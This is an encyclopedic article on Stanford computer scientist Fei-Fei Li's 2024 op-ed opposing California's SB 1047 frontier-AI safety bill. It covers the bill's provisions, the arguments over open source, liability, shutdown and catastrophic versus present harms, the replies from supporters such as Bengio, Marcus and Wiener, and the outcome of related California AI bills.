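# Fei-Fei Li's 2024 public opposition to California's SB 1047

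## The bill and its critic in August 2024

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to prevent catastrophes such as those caused by weapons of mass destruction and severe cyberattacks. On 6 August 2024, with the bill before the State Assembly, Fortune published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), an op-ed in which the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would punish developers, damage open-source work and cripple academic research. The bill's supporters answered that she had misread it, and some of her critics objected to her ties to a venture capital firm campaigning against it. The legislature passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor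 Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

An AI model of the kind at issue in SB 1047 is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, software exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Engineers call the computing work involved "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations. The bill's central figure was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. In a June 2024 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken roughly a tenth of that.

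Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, and it can cost far less than the original training. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). It compared this with OpenAI's statement that its models' behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee calculated to be about 200,000 tokens.

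A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model, or publish the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. People on all sides of the SB 1047 debate usually called such models "open source". The committee saw an advantage in letting independent experts examine how these models work, and a danger that people with bad intentions could alter them to make deepfake pornography or targeted propaganda.

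### The July text

When Li wrote, the California Legislature was considering the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as amended on 3 July. It applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, or if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The July text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed both compute thresholds but not the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

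The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies fine-tuned with less compute than the limit, and copies combined with other software. A "developer" was whoever did the original training, or whoever did enough fine-tuning to create a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned below the limit was therefore still a derivative of the first developer's model.

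What the developer had to guard against was "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model supplied precise instructions for the attack;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had done it;
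- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill excluded from the list any harm caused by information from a covered model if the same information was publicly accessible elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm.

Some duties applied before training began. The developer would have had to secure the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which opponents called a "kill switch". It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, the core of the scheme. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.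 It also had to describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it, account for the effects of later modifications to the model, and set out the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance, and the Frontier Model Division would have received a copy of the protocol. The July text specified only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty.

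Before using or releasing the finished model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer also had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to commercial or public use.

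The bill also set obligations that continued after a model's release. It required a senior executive to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, an independent auditor to check compliance annually. Developers were required to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including theft of the weights, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Among other duties, companies that run large computing clusters were required to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

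The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any provision and the Labor Commissioner sue over the whistleblower protections. For violations from 2026 on, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. At the bill's $100 million floor, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages, but they could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if it had already caused physical injury, death, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance and reviewed the annual certificates under a five-member board, including one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia.

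Besides regulating developers, the bill provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research into safe AI and for what the text called "equitable innovation". CalCompute would go ahead only if the legislature funded it in a later budget.

### From outline to Assembly

Senator Scott Wiener had outlined the idea a year earlier, in September 2023, in SB 294, an "intent bill", which lets California lawmakers collect reactions before they write a full text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, described most of what SB 1047 later contained: safety testing for models above a compute threshold, disclosure of the developer's plans to the state, liability for foreseeable harm, customer checks by cloud companies, and CalCompute. Wiener compared AI with social media, which in his view society had adopted without first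 weighing the risks.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. His office argued in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development* that California had to act because Congress was "paralyzed". The bill had three sponsors, which in California means outside groups that promote a bill and help shape it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on machine learning, endorsed the bill on the day he introduced it.

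The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) moved through the Senate almost without dissent. FastDemocracy's record lists three committee votes with none opposed, then passage on the floor by 32 to 1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved the bill 8–0 on 18 June, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 9–1 on 2 July.

Both Assembly committees also amended the bill. An earlier draft had let developers exempt a model from most duties by certifying, before training, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist. The privacy committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, so every developer of a covered model had the same obligations. The committee also made outside audits compulsory and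 rewrote the shutdown requirement, which had alarmed open-source developers. The July amendments then dropped a plan for the state to accredit auditors and gave the Labor Commissioner a role in enforcement.

The first organized opposition came from business. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's "confusing and infeasible requirements" and argued that the federal government should regulate AI safety (CalChamber, 2024). Two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill. By mid-July, Fortune (2024) was describing "frantic pushback" from leaders across the AI industry, some of whom had earlier asked for regulation. Developers and users of open models also resisted the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, found disagreement in civil society and the public sector too, and cited Li as its example.

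SB 1047's influence could extend beyond California. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) advised that even if the bill failed, it could serve as a model for other legislation.

### Fei-Fei Li

Li owes her scientific reputation chiefly to ImageNet, a large database of pictures that researchers used to train and test object-recognition programs. It earned her the nickname "godmother of AI", according to Fortune's profile *Fei-Fei Li*. She later became a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI and machine learning at Google Cloud, the company's computing-services business. In 2024 she held a chair in computer science at Stanford and co-directed its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) with the philosopher John Etchemendy. Her author note in The Hill also lists membership of the National Academy of Engineering and the National Academy of Medicine. That year she was also building a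 startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm at issue in the later criticism of her.

In Washington, Li had spent years campaigning mainly for computing power for universities. She and Etchemendy called for a national research cloud in late 2019, according to Stanford RegLab, a policy research group. They argued in *National AI Research Resource*, published by Stanford HAI in 2020, that public researchers lacked the compute and large datasets that modern AI depends on. Google had just spent nearly $1.5 million of computing on a single chatbot, more than almost any academic project could afford. They wanted the federal government to give university researchers affordable access to powerful machines and to government data, and the heads of 22 leading universities had signed a letter in support.

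VentureBeat (2020) reported that by June 2020 Congress was considering a bill to plan a national research cloud, backed by Amazon's cloud division, Google and Mozilla. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li estimated that the cloud would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. She pointed out that no American university had ready access to the computing power needed to train GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model.

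Li took the campaign to President Joe Biden on 20 June 2023, when he met a group of AI experts in San Francisco at an event Governor Newsom also joined (*In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’*, Los Angeles Times, 2023). Li and her Stanford colleague Rob Reich later wrote in a piece for Stanford HAI (2023) that they had urged Biden to treat AI as a "moonshot" and invest in it as the government had invested in NASA. They counted 32 significant AI breakthroughs from industry in the previous year, compared with three from universities and none from government. They discussed regulation briefly, writing that deepfakes were "a very real near-term threat" that called for careful rules, but that stifling innovation could hand leadership to another power and deprive the world of life-saving discoveries.

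Three months later she testified before a US Senate committee. In her prepared statement, *Fei-Fei Li's Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security* (2023), she called for privacy and fairness safeguards and for public research money. In March 2024 she attended Biden's State of the Union address. In an interview the next day, which Connecticut Public carried as *Why one AI expert was pleased Biden addressed AI* (2024), she called AI policy "absolutely bipartisan" and said her group had begun working with the White House in 2019, under Donald Trump.

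Li's record gave California legislators good reason to take notice when she opposed SB 1047. Unlike the trade associations, she could speak about university research as an insider. She had also publicly called for some form of AI regulation. She was an especially awkward opponent for Wiener because his office had presented the bill's CalCompute proposal in 2023 as building on Stanford's National Research Cloud proposal. The bill therefore contained a state version of the project she had promoted since 2019. Her op-ed called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute.

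It also appeared at a useful moment for the bill's opponents. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills would cost the state, held its first hearing on SB 1047 the next day, 7 August. If the committee passed the bill, it would still need a majority on the Assembly floor, the Senate's consent to the Assembly's changes, and the signature of Newsom, who had met with Li and Biden the previous summer.

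## Li's case against the bill

Li opposed SB 1047 publicly before she wrote about it for Fortune. In mid-July 2024, a Fortune news report named her among the bill's critics, along with Andrew Ng, a former head of the Google Brain research group, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a compilation by a group that campaigned against the bill, includes a short statement in which Li called the bill "well intended" but predicted that it would harm academic AI, the open-source community and "little tech", meaning startups and other small technology companies. She gave her reasons in her Fortune op-ed of 6 August.

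### The argument of the op-ed

Li opened by saying that any AI policy must encourage innovation, set appropriate restrictions and limit the side effects of those restrictions. She argued that SB 1047 failed this standard and would mainly hurt universities, the public sector and small companies, which already trailed the technology giants. Four of her five objections were about damage the bill would do, and the fifth was about harms it would not address.

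Li first argued that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the model's original developer liable. But no developer can predict every use of a model, and she thought this was especially true of "budding coders and entrepreneurs". She argued that developers who feared liability for misuse they could not foresee would "pull back and act defensively", and innovation would suffer.

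This objection is strongest for general-purpose models. Such a model can write almost any kind of text or code, so even a careful developer can never check every use, and the surest protection is to release less. The July text gave the worry some basis because it required developers to account for later modifications to their models. But Li's conclusion follows only if the bill would have punished developers for harm they could not reasonably have prevented and would have applied to the beginners and entrepreneurs she had in mind.

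Ng made the same argument with an analogy in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law Is Bad for Everyone*. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, Ng wrote, they would either close down or make motors too small to be of much use. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but society would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng concluded that regulators should govern applications, meaning products built for particular needs, and leave the underlying technology alone. Li objected to this bill's rules for models but, unlike Ng, did not rule out all such rules.

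Li's objection about open source was to the full shutdown requirement, or "kill switch". She wrote that every model above a certain threshold would need a mechanism for shutting it down at any time. Someone who spent months adapting a downloaded model could then lose that work if the model disappeared. That risk would give people less reason to write code on top of shared models or to collaborate on them. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, similarly summarized her point as being that developers would be unlikely to build on a model that could stop working under the shutdown rule.

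Li concluded that the requirement would "devastate" the open-source community, which she credited with innovations such as GPS, MRI scanners and the internet. The examples are imprecise (the US military built GPS), but her argument does not depend on them.

A stronger version of the argument is that the bill could reduce the supply of open models. A company cannot switch off copies of a model that run on strangers' computers, so if the law required it to be able to, it might never publish the weights. Li did not make this argument explicitly, but Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA, came close to it in a comment attached to *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a petition to Governor Newsom. Jain wrote that open-source developers rely on language models trained by large organizations, and that the bill would make it far too risky for those organizations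 to release their weights. Whether the argument holds depends on whose copies the developer would have had to shut down.

Li also argued that reducing the supply of open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Academic researchers need to collaborate and to have access to models and data, she said, and computer science students learn by studying open-weight models. These students and researchers also have much less data and computing power than large companies. Losing access to open models would therefore hit universities especially hard, because most could not train their own, as a company perhaps could.

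That phrase is much stronger than the reasoning behind it. Li gave no estimate of how many models would disappear, and she did not say why models below the bill's threshold would be inadequate for teaching or research. This objection also depends on her objection to the kill switch, because she described no other way the bill would harm universities at their current level of spending.

Other academics extended the argument to safety research. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the veto petition, wrote that the bill would kill the open-source development on which AI research depends, including work on AI safety. After the veto, Russell Wald, the executive director of HAI, told The Stanford Daily that he feared a law aimed at companies would end up preventing students from doing safety research, most of which takes place at universities (*Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety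 bill*, 2024). If they were right, the bill would have weakened the field it depended on for its safety tests.

Li also objected to the bill's threshold, which she called "arbitrary." She described it as covering models that used a certain amount of computing power or cost $100 million to train, though the July text required both. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold in 2024. But she argued that if the country shifted investment from the private to the public sector, as she wanted, universities would build larger models that the bill would cover.

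By this argument, the bill would affect universities directly, but only if public spending increased greatly. In 2020 she had put the cost of a national research cloud at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, so a single $100 million training run would have taken 1 to 10 percent of its annual budget. A run of that size is conceivable, but one project would have needed an unusually large share of a cloud used by many universities.

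Near the end of her argument, Li wrote that she found it "most alarming" that the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes. She argued that a law should deal with the real dangers of a technology, but SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, so it would restrict innovation without protecting anyone. Her case needed this point because a supporter could otherwise accept all the drawbacks she described and still think the bill worthwhile.

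Li did not mention the critical harms that the bill was written to prevent, or argue that they were unlikely or that the bill would fail to reduce them. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, made part of that argument the next day in a letter to Wiener. According to CalChamber's (2024) summary, Lofgren described the bill as skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and said that it largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes.

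### What Li wanted instead

Li wrote that she was not against governing AI and that legislation was "critical" to its safe development. As her main alternative, she urged the country to invest more in public-sector AI, repeating the call for a "moonshot mentality" that she had made to President Biden. She said that AI policy should empower open-source development, establish "uniform and well-reasoned rules" and build consumer confidence. She offered to work with Wiener on new legislation.

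Few of these ideas were concrete. Li named no sum of money, agency or program. She did not say which developers her uniform rules should cover, what the rules should require, or whether "uniform" meant that Congress should write them. She proposed no rule on bias or deepfakes, although the bill's failure to address them was her most serious complaint. She also did not suggest an amendment to SB 1047, such as a narrower shutdown requirement or an exemption for universities. Her offer to Wiener was the only idea anyone could have acted on that week.

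Two days later, Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener together with EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. They supported the aim of responsible AI development and thanked his staff for engaging with outside groups. They shared Li's worry about open source, but they wanted Wiener to improve the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community, whereas Li treated the bill in her op-ed as something to replace.

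California legislators also considered concrete proposals for public AI research that year. *Russell Wald*, a page in CalMatters' database of legislative testimony, shows that Wald testified for HAI in April 2024 on SB 893, a bill about a California Artificial Intelligence Research Hub. SB 1047 also contained CalCompute, which Wiener moved to the University of California on 15 August, nine days after the op-ed. The bill's supporters wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) that this would support open-source and academic researchers who might lack access to large-scale computing. The change was close to what Li had asked for, although CalCompute still had no funding.

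### The researchers who agreed with her

Many of the academics who opposed SB 1047 shared Li's concern for open source, but some also doubted that the dangers were real, an argument she did not make. Context Fund quotes Ng dismissing the prospect of AI taking over as a "dystopian science-fiction scenario" with little basis in reality. LeCun, a Turing Award winner like Hinton and Bengio, advised policymakers not to listen to "fringe AI doomers". In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and said that people were confusing software that sounds intelligent with real intelligence, though he accepted that some AI projects, such as autonomous weapons, were dangerous.

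Ng argued against the bill again on 29 August, as it was heading to Newsom's desk, warning in TIME's *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (2024) that enacting it would be "a grave mistake". LeCun's position was less independent than his academic standing might suggest, because his employer, Meta, was also fighting the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Meta had told lawmakers the bill would deter innovation in California.

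Wald's view was close to Ng's. He told The Stanford Daily that regulators should focus on the effects of AI rather than govern the technology itself. He considered much of the fear around AI unfounded and the dangers that motivated the bill speculative. Yet he favored mandatory incident reporting, modeled on aviation, so that consumers could alert companies to problems and companies could track them. SB 1047 also included a reporting rule, but it required developers to report safety incidents to the state.

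Ben Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist, saw "absolutely no need" for the bill, according to remarks quoted by Context Fund. He expected it to strengthen those who already had the most resources, at a time when the government was failing to enforce antitrust law. Li had also worried about the technology giants' advantage, but she attributed it to their data and computing power.

The petition for a veto came late in the campaign. Its first signatory was Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Anyscale, according to *Ion Stoica*, The AI Conference's announcement of a panel on which he was to discuss the bill with Wiener. The petitioners told Newsom they supported "thoughtful regulation" grounded in evidence, but said SB 1047 would stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small businesses.

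The petition had 228 entries by 16 September. Going by the titles people gave, ten were professors or lecturers and eight were students. Most of the others were founders, executives, engineers and investors, and at least four people signed twice. The academics included Gonzalez, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and LeCun, who signed as a professor at New York University. Ganguli asked the governor to regulate uses of AI and not to make people afraid to release open models. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objected that the bill would divert resources from core academic programs on the university's campuses. Li, Ng and Wald were not on the list.

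Two other letters came more directly from universities. One, from students and faculty of the University of California, had 70 signatories by Context Fund's count: 43 academics in California, 21 academics elsewhere and 6 people from industry. The signatories called the bill "fundamentally wrongheaded" and accused its authors of using "scientifically unfounded methods" to tackle "questionably real problems". They expected the bill to damage education, research and economic development.

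CalChamber described what was probably the same letter on 9 August, three days after Li's op-ed. The signatories were faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Writing from a "researcher-centric" perspective, they warned that developers would release fewer open models and that the bill's exemptions for open-weight models were inadequate. They also called AI risk forecasting and capability assessments unscientific. If they were right, no developer could have carried out the bill's safety tests properly, whatever the threshold.

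The other letter came from staff and alumni of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). They called the bill a "significant threat" to their ability to advance research and its rules burdensome and unrealistic. Context Fund quotes only one sentence of the letter and does not give its date or the number of signatories. Because alumni could sign, even a long list of names would have been a poor measure of opinion among Caltech's AI researchers.

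### Did most AI academics oppose the bill?

Some opponents claimed to speak for the research community. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, added a message to the veto petition "on behalf of the CA scientific and startup community". With Li, Ng, LeCun and the university letters all against SB 1047, a legislator might easily have concluded that most AI academics opposed it.

The numbers do not support that conclusion. Context Fund counted 64 academics on the University of California letter. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the bill sponsors' count of more than 70 academic researchers in favor, including Bengio and Hinton. The totals are almost equal, and each comes from a group with a stake in the result.

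Both counts also include only people who chose to sign, so the totals depend on how widely each side recruited. They do not show how many researchers declined to sign or never saw the letter. The categories may differ too, since the University of California signatories included graduate students, while the sponsors referred only to "academic researchers". Neither count came from a survey of a representative sample of AI researchers, which would be needed to show that a majority opposed the bill.

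Prominent academics disagreed about the bill. On 7 August, the day after Li's op-ed appeared, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) declared their "strong support" for it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard, and Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, where Stoica, Gonzalez and Recht also taught. On 15 August, Bengio (2024) replied to Li directly in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He expressed "enormous respect" for her scientific work but disagreed with her about the bill, and pointed out that many other experts supported it.

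### Li's position after the veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that the state would work with several AI experts, including Li, on new safeguards. The Stanford Daily asked her for comment in October 2024, and she did not respond.

By December she had signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a proposal that the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song co-wrote. According to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024), its main recommendations were a better understanding of AI's risks, more transparency about how developers design and build models, closer monitoring of harm after release, and methods for managing the risks. Song criticized many of the AI bills then before American legislatures as rushed and ad hoc.

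The proposal was more specific than Li's op-ed about what regulation should achieve. Like SB 1047, it called for developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. Her signature is evidence that she favored these aims, but she could support them and still reject the bill's rules on liability and shutdown. It is not evidence that she had changed her mind about the bill.

The same caution applies to her role in 2025. In a California State Senate press release about his later AI bill, SB 53, Wiener's office named Li as a co-leader of the working group that Newsom had convened. The group's recommendations were the joint work of several experts, so they may not reflect what Li herself thought of the objections to her op-ed.

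## The supporters' case and the dispute over which harms matter

Supporters of SB 1047 began from voluntary promises that leading AI companies had made, at the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, to test their most powerful models for serious risks. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that "the heart" of his bill was to make the largest laboratories run these tests. He thought the public should not have to depend on unenforceable commitments.

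### Making the promise enforceable

Four days before Wiener's letter, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig had made a similar case to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. They called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Under the bill, a developer would not need a license or a state agency's permission to train or release a model. It would assess its own risks, and it would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe, that is, liable no matter how careful it had been. Wiener contrasted this approach with the licensing system that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023.

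Supporters preferred a law to voluntary commitments mainly because of competition. A company that delays a release to finish its safety tests can lose customers to a rival that skips them. A voluntary commitment would not stop the rival, whereas a law would bind both companies. Bengio wrote in his Fortune reply to Li that legal commitments would "level the competitive playing field". A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Garrison Lovely of The American Prospect that voluntary commitments work until companies come close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure outweighs them.

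According to The Markup, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo said that a safety process failed in 2022, when Microsoft deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The example supports the bill's whistleblower protections, which Bengio and colleagues strongly endorsed, more than its compute threshold, because the bill would probably not have covered the 2022 model. Even the most advanced models known in mid-2024 were below that threshold.

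Bengio praised the bill for relying on companies to assess their own risks, but he also wrote that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework". The July text partly resolved this tension. Companies would have designed and run their own tests, but they would also have faced outside audits and possible lawsuits from the Attorney General.

The industry had also promised less than the bill required. Bengio and colleagues wrote only that large developers had committed to "many" of the bill's safety measures. SB 1047 added annual certificates, incident reports and fines, so a company could intend to keep its promises and still have reasons to oppose the bill. Lovely thought the industry mainly feared the precedent of an enforceable rule, and quoted a researcher at a leading AI company who said the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad".

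Some investors had dismissed the bill as a response to science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that if the risks were imaginary, companies should not mind being accountable for them. The argument holds for liability for a catastrophe, which would cost companies nothing if no catastrophe occurred, but it is less convincing for tests, audits and paperwork, which cost money either way.

Bengio shared Li's wish for a "moonshot mentality", though he thought an AI moonshot needed rigorous safety protocols. Like Li, he would have preferred federal rules, but he wrote that the states had to act because Congress was gridlocked. The joint letter added that the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending *Chevron* deference, the practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Bengio hoped that further amendments to the bill would address some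 of the industry's concerns. According to a note that Fortune printed with his piece, Wiener's office facilitated it.

Bengio disagreed with Li most sharply about open source. He called himself a lifelong supporter of it but did not consider it "an end in itself". He pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could recall the model after its release. Bengio concluded that society should weigh the risks of much more capable models democratically before developers published them, instead of leaving the choice to the most reckless company.

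Bengio's example shows why the timing of safeguards matters for open models. SB 1047 would not have prevented the harm he described, because it fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm. He was using a present harm to argue for a bill about future ones, while Li objected that the bill didn't address present harms.

### Marcus's open letter

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had founded an AI company and sold it to Uber, wrote Li an open letter. He wrote it on or after 7 August, since he quoted the joint letter of that date. Marcus said he had long known Li and believed she had argued in good faith. But he thought she had misdescribed the bill's rules on liability, shutdown and coverage, and he asked her to reconsider.

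Marcus also objected more broadly that Li, despite saying she favored AI governance, made no concrete suggestion for dealing with mass casualties, weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or models that commit serious crimes on their own. He favored SB 1047 partly because he saw "no other serious proposal on offer", and he said he would welcome discussion of alternatives.

It is fair to criticize the op-ed for offering no alternative, but this is a weaker argument for the bill, because a critic can show that a law would do more harm than good without proposing a better one. The lack of an alternative matters most to someone who already thinks the danger is serious and near, and Li never said whether she thought so.

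Marcus's other objection was that many industries, including pharmaceuticals, aviation and automobiles, must evaluate the safety of their products against set standards. He repeated the joint letter's claim that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more regulation than potentially catastrophic AI systems. Li had not addressed this comparison.

Opponents could answer with Ng's point about motors, that drugs, aircraft and cars are finished products with known uses, while a general-purpose model is closer to a component. They could also answer that AI had no settled tests, as the University of California researchers had argued when they called capability assessments unscientific. Wiener replied that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a detailed draft in July 2024 on managing the misuse of general-purpose models. He acknowledged that the guidance was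 not final but thought a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never legislate.

### Present harms and catastrophes

Representative Lofgren, like Li, had complained that SB 1047 neglected present harms such as bias and deepfakes. Wiener replied to her in a letter of 11 August that Congress often combines proposals on one subject in a single package, but California's legislature considers bills one by one and rarely expects one bill to solve a whole problem. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine on deepfakes, discrimination, misinformation and watermarking, and added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting those bills.

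In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply on behalf of Encode Justice to congressional Democrats who opposed SB 1047, Sunny Gandhi conceded that the bill did not address deepfakes or misinformation and agreed that those problems needed regulation. But he called the choice between present and future harms a false one and wanted a "both/and" approach.

Wiener and Gandhi's logic was sound. Omitting bias is a reason to reject a bill on catastrophic risk only if the bill takes the place of one on bias, or if the catastrophic risk does not deserve a law, and Li argued neither. But all nine of Wiener's examples were still bills on 11 August, so his answer depended on what the legislature and Newsom did with them.

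Five of the bills became law, three of them on elections. AB 2355 requires political advertisements to disclose the use of AI, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. AB 2655 requires large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and AB 2839 bans people from knowingly distributing such material around elections. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) promoted both, among other measures, on 17 September. AB 1836 lets people sue over unauthorized digital replicas of the dead; Foley & Lardner's *Decoding California's Recent AI Laws* (2024) mentions AI clones of deceased actors among the subjects of that year's legislation. The fifth law, SB 942, covers tools for detecting AI-generated content, and Newsom signed it on 19 September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

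Legislators stopped the other four bills but passed close substitutes for two of them. According to CalMatters, AB 1856, on intimate deepfakes, and SB 933, on AI-generated child sexual abuse images, stalled in committee on 15 August. In September, SB 926, also on intimate deepfakes, became law, as did AB 1831 and SB 1381, also on AI-generated child sexual abuse images. AB 3211, on standards for showing where digital content came from, failed on 31 August. The legislature returned to that subject in 2025 with AB 853. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that law requires cameras to record the origin of their images by default from 2028.

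AB 2930, the bill on bias, did worse. It would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact. It originally covered housing, finance, legal services and employment, but was narrowed to employment alone. Even that version went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, tried again with AB 1018 but held it back in September 2025 after the technology industry raised concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

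Wiener's answer was therefore strong on deepfakes but weak on discrimination, the first harm Li had named. There is no sign that SB 1047 caused the shortfall on discrimination. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he pointed to 17 other AI bills he had just signed, Fortune (2024) reported. Laws on present harms also faced legal challenges. Christopher Kohls, who makes online videos, sued over AB 2839 and AB 2655 the day Newsom signed them, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, and on 2 October a federal judge blocked AB 2839, citing free-speech concerns.

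### How good was the evidence of catastrophic risk?

Li could have made a better argument for her priorities by pointing out that present harms such as deepfakes already had documented victims in August 2024. The catastrophic harms were still forecasts, and no AI model was known to have made a mass-casualty attack possible.

Wiener said his bill was about new pathogens and cyberattacks on banks or the electric grid, not "Terminator" scenarios. He cited OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST, which had all identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area of risk. He also quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and said such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Gandhi added that AI systems had already given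 practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system that could do rudimentary web hacking.

Most of this was expert judgment about a trend. Help with one step of making a weapon is not enough to produce one, and the bill excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, so the relevant question was what a model added to a search engine or a textbook. A press release from Wiener's State Senate office cited a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. This is evidence of widespread worry among specialists, but not an estimate of how likely an attack was.

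Bengio and colleagues wrote that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks was unknown, but that some could emerge within years. They also predicted that dropping the bill's basic measures would more clearly be a mistake within a year, when more capable models arrived.

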